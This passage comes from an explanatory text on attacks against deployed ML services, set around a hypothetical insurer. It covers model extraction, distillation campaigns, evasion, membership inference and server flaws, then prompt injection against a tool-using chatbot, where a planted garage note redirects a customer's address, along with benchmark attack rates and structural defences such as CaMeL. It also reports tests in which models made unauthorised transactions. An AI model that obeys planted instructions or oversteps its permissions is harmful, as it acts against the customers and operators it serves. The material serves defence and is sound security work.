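| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 | w₂ = −1 |

The attacker now has the model and can calculate predictions for new drivers without the API. For a driver at (1, 1), the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the probability is 0.5. If the last query had been (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 1), the attack would have failed, because none of the three queries would have revealed the effect of claim-free years.

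Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training. The researchers also copied their own models on Amazon's live service. One of these, which had ten possible answers instead of two, took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and cost $0.07.

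A similar method may work on Tarnbrook's quote API, even though it returns a price. If the pricing model multiplies a base price by a factor for each feature, the logarithm of the price is a weighted sum, so the attacker again has linear equations to solve.

A decision tree sends each driver down a series of yes-or-no branches to an end point with a fixed price. The attacker can use the price to identify which end point a driver reached. If a 20-year-old's quote is £900 and a 30-year-old's is £600, the attacker tries 25, then keeps halving the range that contains the change until they find the exact age at which the price drops. Repeating this for every feature reveals the tree. On BigML, another prediction service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries.

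An attacker can search much faster by sending requests with missing fields, since a tree may then return the value of an intermediate branch. This reduced the queries needed for one large tree from 101,057 to 29,609. Tarnbrook can prevent this speedup by rejecting incomplete requests, with little inconvenience to honest customers.

### What makes extraction more expensive

Rounding the answers introduces errors into the attacker's equations. In the worked example, rounding to two decimal places makes little difference, and the attacker recovers weights of 1.99 and −1.00. Rounding to one decimal place gives weights of 1.69 and −1.35, which is a poor copy. The attacker can send more queries to average out some of the error.

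Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks on logistic models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used no probabilities. For a decision tree that predicted prices, rounding the confidence score did not hinder the attack, because the predicted price alone identified the branch.

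If an API returns only a label, such as "likely to claim" or "unlikely to claim", the attacker has to search for the points where the label changes. With no claim-free years, the example model switches at a mileage of 0.5, and ten queries that halve the range each time locate this to within a thousandth. Those ten queries yield only one equation relating the model's weights and constant. Labels also can't reveal the size of the weights, because doubling every weight and the constant would leave all the labels the same.

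Copying a two-class linear model exactly took about 2,050 queries on average when the API returned only class labels, fifty times as many as when it returned probabilities. Making an approximate copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs took 827 queries using labels alone.

Larger models are harder to copy because they have more unknowns and their equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to train a copy to fit the API's answers, and the copy may end up slightly wrong. For small neural networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 5,410 queries to reach 99.9% agreement with the original. When the API returned only labels, they needed 108,200 queries to reach about 99%, and they doubted that this was cheaper than paying to use the service. They did not test models that combine many trees, but they suspected that these would be harder to copy.

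Commercial language models are far too large to copy in this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted one layer (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Each time a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), its final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 4,000 internal numbers and 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently. Once the attacker has more lists of scores than there are internal numbers, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can count the independent lists to learn how many internal numbers the model has, and use the same lists to recover the final layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation.

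OpenAI's API showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let callers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, compared their probabilities with that of a fixed fifth token, and repeated this across the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They estimated that the same attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

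OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they stole. Their result matters mainly because two convenient API options, used together, exposed information that neither company had meant to publish.

### Copying abilities instead of weights

A competitor rarely needs a strong model's weights, because it can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but customers of the large suppliers need permission to distil the suppliers' models.

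Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests mainly targeted programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

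Each account sent about 670 requests on average, which an active programmer could easily do. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt, and some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing.

The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The senders tried to make the model write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google normally summarises this reasoning. It says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

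In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies and say the activity dates back to late 2024. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

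ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models. The accusers also have their own interests. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, large-scale copying is hard to dismiss, because the two companies and the agencies describe similar methods and the companies can see their own traffic. How much the copying contributed to any rival model is much less certain.

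Google Threat Intelligence Group considers distillation a risk to those who develop and sell models, not to ordinary users. Its example is a financial analysis model that a competitor might clone. Tarnbrook's pricing model is a plausible target for the same reason. A rival that could predict Tarnbrook's prices could undercut them slightly for the most profitable drivers and leave the rest to Tarnbrook.

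### Evasion by repeated probing

An attacker can also look for inputs that the model gets wrong without learning how it works. At Tarnbrook, a dishonest customer might start from his true details, change one answer at a time and keep any change that lowers the price. With five answers and ten believable values for each, he needs at most 50 queries, whereas trying every combination would take 100,000. He may miss the cheapest combination this way, but he only needs one that is cheap enough.

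Much of the research on evasion uses a faster method, which computes a gradient. The gradient shows how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, so the attacker knows what to alter first. Computing it directly requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't normally have, but they can estimate it from many queries or compute it on an extracted copy of the model.

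In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues summed up their doubts about this research in the phrase "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group had worked with people in industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. If they are right, a company that spends its budget on defences against gradient attacks may neglect simpler and more common tricks.

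*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument four years later about network intrusion detectors. Attackers do not have these detectors' weights, and the detectors are not designed to answer queries from outsiders. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model or access to its outputs.

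Unlike a network detector, Tarnbrook's quote API is meant to answer strangers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change and then tries many candidates. It assumes that a real attacker could do much the same without gradients, by making random changes and keeping the best one each time, but this isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

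The distillation campaigns show that some real adversaries send millions of queries to learn from a model, which is evidence that query attacks are not only academic. But these adversaries trained their own models on the victim model's outputs, which doesn't require its gradients, so the campaigns don't contradict the claim about gradients. For Tarnbrook, a customer who tries fifty sets of answers is a more realistic threat than one who estimates gradients.

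### Membership inference

Membership inference is possible because models often fit their training records better than new ones. Suppose an attacker knows a driver's details and whether she made a claim. If the claim-prediction API gives an unusually high probability to the actual outcome, her record may have been in the training data. To judge what is unusual, the attacker can train comparison models on similar data, some with her record and some without it, and check which group's predictions for her are closer to the API's.

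The way researchers measure success makes a large difference. Imagine a million drivers, of whom 10,000 are in the training data, and two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it identifies | 50%, or 5,000 people | 5%, or 500 people |
| Non-members it wrongly accuses | 10%, or 99,000 people | 0.01%, or 99 people |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 70% | 52.5% |
| Chance that an accusation is right | 5% | 83% |

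Attack A has much higher average accuracy than attack B, which does little better than guessing, but only attack B gives its user a reason to believe any particular accusation. A useful test therefore measures how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as one wrong accusation per 10,000 non-members. An attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is a serious privacy failure for them, even if it reveals nothing about everyone else.

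Extracting a model can reduce the number of queries needed for attacks on privacy. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries to a face-recognition model to reconstruct one person's face. Tramèr and colleagues copied the same model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data without querying the service again. A copied model also helps an attacker test whether a particular record was in the training data, which this attack did not do.

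Neither Anthropic nor Google describes anyone using queries to identify people in the training data. One reason is that knowing somebody once had a Tarnbrook car policy is worth little, and there are easier ways to find out. A model trained only on patients with one illness would be a better target, so its owner has to test for membership inference even without reports of real attacks.

### The software that serves the model

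The attacks so far work even if Tarnbrook's software has no bugs, but the model server can also have ordinary security flaws. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described a series of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used model server. An attacker could send an oversized request without logging in and get back an error message containing the name of a private area of the server's memory. By passing that name to another function, the attacker could read and change the memory and eventually take control of the server. NVIDIA released a fix.

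In November 2025, Oligo, the company that discovered the ShadowRay attacks on compute clusters, found that several model servers contained the same dangerous messaging code, which developers had copied from one project to another. The code received messages over a network and rebuilt them with pickle, the format that lets malicious model files run commands, so anyone who could reach that network connection could run commands on the server. A company that replaced one affected product with another might have kept the same flaw.

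An attacker who takes over a server this way gets the whole model without sending thousands of queries. They may also be able to change prices or read the details customers submit. A team that starts from a data-flow diagram has a good chance of noticing this threat, because using STRIDE involves checking the model server for information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

Some attackers don't need to exploit a flaw, because some model servers answer anyone who connects. Internet scans in 2026 found such servers, including many that ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. A stranger can use these servers at the owner's expense. The scans counted open servers, not break-ins, and an open server on a hobbyist's computer is a much smaller problem than one with access to customers' data.

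An attacker can also send queries to run up the owner's costs. OWASP's *Input threats* lists resource exhaustion among the attacks on a deployed model. With a language model, a short request can trigger a very long answer, and the owner pays for the computing time or pays the supplier's bill. Tarnbrook's pricing model is cheap to run, but Tarnbrook might pay for vehicle data in the lookup step at, say, 2p a request. A million false requests would then cost £20,000, even if the service never slowed down.

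### Leaks between customers

Different customers' requests run on the same machines, so one customer can sometimes learn about another from how long an answer takes. Suppose Tarnbrook's lookup program takes 5 milliseconds to fetch a car's history if it is in the cache and 80 milliseconds if it isn't. Someone who asks for a quote on a neighbour's car and gets a fast answer can infer that someone else recently asked about it.

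Language-model servers often cache their processing of the start of a prompt. If two customers' prompts begin with the same words, the server returns the first token of its response to the later prompt sooner. An attacker who shares the cache could guess another customer's prompt a piece at a time and treat each fast response as a sign of a correct guess. Random network delays make the signal less reliable, so the attacker may need many attempts.

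Grouping requests for the processor is another source of leaks. Engineers call each group a "batch", but the requests arrive live and stay together for a fraction of a second, unlike in batch scoring. The time one request takes can depend on the others in its group. A programming error can also return an answer to the wrong customer.

Most of these leaks are known from experiments, but faults in shared caches have affected real users. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in a caching library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, though no attacker was involved. An attacker with access to the same machine can also learn about the model itself. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

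### What each control slows, and what it costs honest users

Rate limits slow any attack that needs many queries, including extraction, probing and membership inference. Suppose Tarnbrook allows each visitor 20 quotes an hour. One visitor would need about 11 days to copy a small neural network with 5,410 queries, but an attacker using a hundred accounts could do it in under three hours. A single visitor could copy a logistic model that takes 41 queries in about two hours. Honest visitors would rarely notice the limit, except perhaps a family comparing many cars.

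Comparison sites are harder to limit because one key may legitimately send thousands of requests an hour. Tarnbrook could require the sites to pass on a random identifier for each visitor, and apply the limit to each visitor as well as each site. OWASP also suggests a cap on total use, which helps against attackers with many accounts. But an attacker could deliberately use up the cap and leave genuine customers without quotes. OWASP accepts that some services, such as emergency dispatch, can't tolerate strict limits.

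Coarser outputs make extraction and membership inference harder. For the claim-prediction API, rounding to two decimal places would satisfy most honest users but provide only modest protection. Prices are harder to coarsen. Rounding every quote up to the next £10 would make the pricing model harder to copy, but it would overcharge customers by about £5 on average and do little to stop a customer looking for a £200 discount.

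Language-model suppliers face the same trade-off. Carlini and colleagues say that removing the option to adjust tokens' scores would stop their attack but also break legitimate uses, such as restricting a model to a fixed set of words. They recommend a narrower change: forbidding users from adjusting scores and reading probabilities in the same request. The attack would then cost about ten times as much, and users who need only one of the options would lose nothing.

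Analysing each account's queries can expose patterns that a simple count misses, such as requests that change one answer at a time or continue all night. This is the most promising control against the dishonest customer, because Tarnbrook can compare his final application with his earlier ones. It also intrudes on privacy, because Tarnbrook has to keep detailed records of people who asked for a price and never bought anything. Someone who corrects a typing mistake may also look suspicious.

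To catch a campaign spread over many accounts, the owner has to combine the queries of all its users. Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates significant privacy risks and that attackers can often defeat existing detectors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that developers can also buy logs of conversations that legitimate users have already had. Even perfect detection would miss this, because those users' accounts are normal.

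The US agencies recommend that suppliers subtly change the answers they give suspected attackers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that suppliers can silently send these users to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay full price for worse answers without knowing why. Tarnbrook should not do this, because a deliberately wrong price could end up in a real customer's contract. It could instead ask a suspicious visitor to confirm their identity.

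Isolation protects against attacks on the server software and leaks between customers. Keeping the model server on a private network barely affects honest users, since they only contact the gateway. Separate caches for each customer prevent one from using response times to learn about another's requests, but they slow down answers and require more memory. Giving each customer a separate server isolates them more fully but may cost too much for a free quote. Isolation does not prevent extraction, because the attacker uses the interface as the owner intended.

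### Whether the interface or the server has caused more known harm

The largest reported abuse by volume has come through the query interface. Anthropic alone counted more than 16 million requests from fraudulent accounts. But the victims are a few companies that sell very advanced models, and neither Anthropic nor Google gives a figure for its losses.

Flaws in the software around models have hurt a wider range of organisations, and the harm is easier to establish. The ShadowRay attackers took over companies' clusters and stole credentials, and the ChatGPT bug exposed users' data. But researchers revealed the Triton and messaging flaws, and a flaw that is reported and fixed may never hurt anyone. The evidence is also uneven, because a hijacked server leaves traces, while a competitor that has copied a pricing model has good reason to hide it.

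For a company like Tarnbrook, the server is probably a more urgent problem than model extraction. A break-in could expose every customer's details, and it costs little to update the software and close the network connection. A company whose main product is the model has more reason to put extraction first.

Incident reports that recorded both the attacker's route and the loss would help settle the question. For distillation, someone would also need to train two otherwise identical models, with and without the copied answers, and compare their abilities. Tarnbrook could run a cheaper test by adding small, harmless quirks to its prices for a few unusual combinations of driver and car. If a rival's prices later showed the same quirks, Tarnbrook would have good evidence that someone had copied its model through the API.

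## Tool-using chatbots: filtering hostile instructions or limiting what the chatbot may do

Tarnbrook's customer chatbot can respond to a hostile request by paying a refund or changing an address, whereas the quote API can only return a number. The chatbot's threat model therefore has to cover the software that carries out requests as well as the language model. Practitioners disagree about which defence to rely on most. Some want to stop the model from obeying hostile instructions by training it and filtering what it reads. Others assume that some hostile instructions will get through, so they limit what the chatbot can do.

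### One turn of a conversation

Suppose a customer cancels the breakdown cover on her car policy and asks the chatbot for her £40 back. Tarnbrook's system handles the message in seven steps:

1. Her browser sends the message to the program that manages the conversation, along with a session token, which proves that she has logged in.
2. The program assembles one long text from the system prompt, a description of each tool, the earlier messages and the new one.
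3. The supplier's model reads this text and proposes a tool call, in this case a policy lookup with her policy number. At this point the call is only text.
4. The program carries out the lookup through the chatbot's shared account.
5. The database returns her policy record, which includes messages from the garage that last repaired her car. The program adds the record to the text and sends everything to the model again.
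6. The model proposes a refund of £40, and the program carries it out through the same account.
7. The model writes a reply, and the program shows it to the customer.

The session token identifies the customer, but the database checks only the chatbot's account, which can open any record. The lookup also puts the garage's words in the same text as Tarnbrook's own instructions.

### How hostile text becomes an action

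The garage's message is dangerous because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The program can put markers around the message to show where it came from, and developers train models to give priority to the system prompt. But the model still processes the markers, the instructions and the message as one sequence of tokens. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command and a visitor's text separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

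Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Suppose a dishonest employee at the garage adds a sentence to the repair notes telling the chatbot to change the customer's address. When the customer later asks about her policy, the chatbot fetches the record, and the model mistakes the sentence for an instruction and proposes the change. The program makes the change because the chatbot's account has permission. The customer may see only an ordinary answer about her cover.

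Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority on someone's behalf and an outsider gets it to use that authority for the outsider's purposes. A customer might try to use Tarnbrook's authority to open a stranger's record, while the garage employee uses the customer's authority against her. Tarnbrook has to deal with both, and a control that stops one may not stop the other.

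### The case for filtering and training

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads. They can also add a second model that inspects each tool result before the main model acts on it, or each proposed tool call before the program carries it out. These defences are attractive because the chatbot keeps all its tools and Tarnbrook doesn't have to redesign anything.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how well such defences work. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Across these settings there are 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal within the same setting gives 629 test cases.

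In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent reads during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might fool it too.

In 2024, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector lowered the success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

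These results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have reached the top of most public prompt injection benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish between models. Researchers still use AgentDojo to test guard models. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer and more realistic benchmark.

The security company Gray Swan created a harder test with model developers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. Participants in a competition looked for attacks on leading models in 28 scenarios. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks that had worked against several models for the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and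 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra, released in September, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol did worse on this set than on the earlier one, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

The Gray Swan attacks are fixed in advance, but Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who improve their attacks by trial and error. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. All the results are for models that reason at length before acting.

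| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards inspect incoming tool results. In the browsing test they also block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both layers. Anthropic says the tests favour the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying.

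OpenAI has made similar progress with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker generates hostile instructions and the model learns to resist them. In internal tests, its models went from resisting 96.23% of indirect attacks to resisting 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Resistance to users who try to override the operator's instructions reached 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found that the previous generation also resisted direct attacks better than those that arrived through tools.

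On this evidence, training and filters work much better than they did two years ago, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates the browsing result. No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but that result depends on safeguards that Anthropic runs in its own products, and a company that uses a model through an API can't assume it has them. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with a weakness in up to 2.3% of real scenarios (at 95% confidence).

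Models from the same developer also vary widely. In the browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Tarnbrook would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever its supplier changed the model. Comparing suppliers is harder still because, as VentureBeat notes, one may publish a score against known attacks while another publishes a success rate for attackers who adapt.

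Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly the same attack reworded, so a supplier that advertises the number of attacks in its training set has not shown that they are varied.

### The case for assuming that some attacks succeed

A defence can do well against known attacks and fail once an attacker studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules) and found that attackers who adapted to the defences could get past them. The study predates the 2026 models, but it is a reason to distrust any filter that only its developer has tested.

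A low success rate can also be misleading when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reached an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5 and said that this "still represents meaningful risk".

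Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares the formula with test results from Anthropic, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
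| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The formula overestimates the danger every time, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's programming test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, about 27 would have had at least one success.

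This is only partly reassuring for Tarnbrook, which has one chatbot. An average over many scenarios doesn't show whether that chatbot is resistant or weak, and an attacker who finds a weak one can succeed repeatedly.

A single planted text can also reach many conversations. Suppose a chain of garages adds the same hostile sentence to all its repair notes, and the chatbot reads it in 10,000 conversations. If each reading has a 0.2% chance of hijacking the conversation, Tarnbrook should expect 20 hijacked conversations. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, though the actual number could be zero or thousands. If each hijacked conversation cost £2,000, the expected loss would be £40,000. A limit of £50 per refund would reduce it to £1,000, even with no improvement in the model's resistance to attacks.

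Some suppliers also doubt that they can eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December that it might never be fully solved. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its benchmark still work on every provider's leading models, although the company has a commercial interest in the result.

### Building limits into the system

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two both assume that an injection may succeed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind such limits: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend building agents for narrower purposes.

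The simplest limit, which Brauchler also recommends, is a permission check on every tool call. Before Tarnbrook's program pays a refund, code outside the model checks that the policy belongs to the logged-in customer, that she paid at least the refund amount, and that Tarnbrook has not already refunded it. Checking only at the start of the conversation isn't enough, because the model may read hostile text later.

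Tarnbrook can strengthen this check by replacing the shared account with the customer's own credentials. At login, the system issues a short-lived key that opens only her records, and the program attaches it to each tool call without exposing it to the model. This stops a customer from opening another customer's record, but the garage employee can still cause harm because the customer's key allows changes to her own address.

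Human approval can cover actions that the key allows but the customer may not want. The approver should be someone other than the attacker who would notice a mistake. A customer who is cheating Tarnbrook would confirm his own refund, so Tarnbrook's staff have to approve refunds. The customer should confirm address changes, because a garage employee could have planted them. The approval screen should take the refund amount or address directly from the proposed call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

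Approval takes time. If Tarnbrook handled 600 refunds a day and each review took two minutes, staff would spend 20 hours a day reviewing them. Reviewing only the largest tenth would take two hours. AWS also describes the risk of automatic approval, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can disguise a harmful command as an innocent one.

OpenAI has tested a weaker form of approval, in which written instructions tell the model when to stop and ask the user. The tests put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

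The remaining failures are a reason to put the approval step in code, where the model can't skip it. The tests also show that models can make unauthorised payments while doing ordinary tasks, so limits on the refund tool would protect Tarnbrook from the chatbot's mistakes as well as from attackers.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The other structural defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, as Brauchler does with product reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this, and the table shows how they apply to Tarnbrook's chatbot.

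| Pattern | How the chatbot would work | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It can't explain or discuss what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any records | It can't change course if a record contains a surprise |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each garage message and returns only "yes" or "no" to a set question | It misses anything the question didn't cover |
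| Dual model | A model without tools reads the messages, and the model with tools handles placeholders for the answers | It can't choose an action on the basis of what a message says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | It can't handle requests that are hard to turn into a program beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a lookup | The reply may ignore details of how she put the question |

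Even when the plan is fixed, hostile text can still change the details of the planned actions. If the plan is to look up a policy and then pay a refund, text in the record can't add an address change, but it might alter the refund amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant that emails its user's schedule to his boss, where a hostile calendar entry can rewrite the message but not change the recipient.

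CaMeL, a system that researchers released in 2025, closes part of this gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how it labels inputs by origin and checks each tool call against a policy. A refund at Tarnbrook would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the list of tools, but no records. It writes a short program that looks up the policy, finds the amount due and pays it.
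2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time.
3. If a line needs information from the garage's messages, the interpreter sends them to a model without tools and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source, such as "payment ledger" or "garage message". A value that it computes from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels. Tarnbrook's policy might say that a refund amount has to come from the payment ledger, so the interpreter would reject an amount from a garage message even if the figure looked reasonable.

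The security of this design depends on the policy, not on whether either model recognises an attack. If Tarnbrook's policy allowed new addresses to come from garage messages, CaMeL would allow the employee's attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove strong guarantees about where data can go. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

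CaMeL also treats the customer's request as trustworthy, because the plan comes from that request. The design therefore protects the customer from the garage, but Tarnbrook still needs the permission checks and the customer's own key to protect itself from a dishonest customer.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises tests on AgentDojo in which CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: disabling tools that the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's instructions after it. CaMeL's loss of usefulness was comparatively modest. But AgentDojo's tasks may make the design look better than it is, because an agent can plan many of them in advance. Conversations in which customers change their minds halfway through would be a harder test.

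Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how much usefulness each design would sacrifice but do not measure it. The loss depends mostly on the chatbot's job. In their example of a customer service chatbot for a furniture shop, a strict list of permitted requests also blocks honest requests the developers didn't foresee. An office assistant loses very little by planning ahead, because incoming emails shouldn't decide which actions it takes.

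### The refund tool with limits

Strict limits suit refunds because most of the decision follows rules. Tarnbrook could let the model work out what the customer wants and leave everything else to code. When the customer asks for her £40, the model proposes a refund for cancelled breakdown cover without naming an amount or a bank account. The refund tool opens the policy with her key, confirms the cancellation, calculates the amount from the payment ledger and sends the money to the card she paid with. It pays refunds of up to £50 immediately and passes requests for larger ones to a member of staff.

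An attacker then has little to gain. A garage employee who hijacks the conversation can at worst trigger a refund to a customer whom Tarnbrook already owes one. A customer who talks the model into proposing a refund for cover he never cancelled gets nothing, because the tool checks the policy.

The limits are less effective for goodwill payments, such as £30 for a customer who waited two hours for a breakdown truck. No ledger entry shows whether Tarnbrook should pay, so somebody has to judge the customer's story, which could be invented. Tarnbrook could allow the chatbot one such payment per customer per year and cap the daily total, with staff taking over once the cap is reached. Training and filtering would still be useful, since they are the only controls that affect how well the model judges the story.

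The rule would also inconvenience honest customers whose cards have expired, because they would have to phone for a refund instead of using the chatbot. If this affected 5% of 600 daily refunds, Tarnbrook would receive 30 extra calls a day. It can compare the cost of handling those calls with the money it expects the rule to save.

### What attackers and researchers have exploited

The largest known theft involving a chatbot product required no prompt injection. Companies connect Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, to their Salesforce customer databases using OAuth tokens, which are keys that let one program read another's data without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from 8 to 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies.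 The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Since the thieves connected to the databases directly, no training or filter on Drift's language model could have stopped them. Tarnbrook's shared account creates the same danger, because anyone who steals its credentials can read every customer's record. A short-lived key that opens only one customer's records would be much less useful to a thief.

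The security company Noma found an injection flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents, and reported it on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The flaw affected organisations that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that copies enquiries from a public web form into the sales database.

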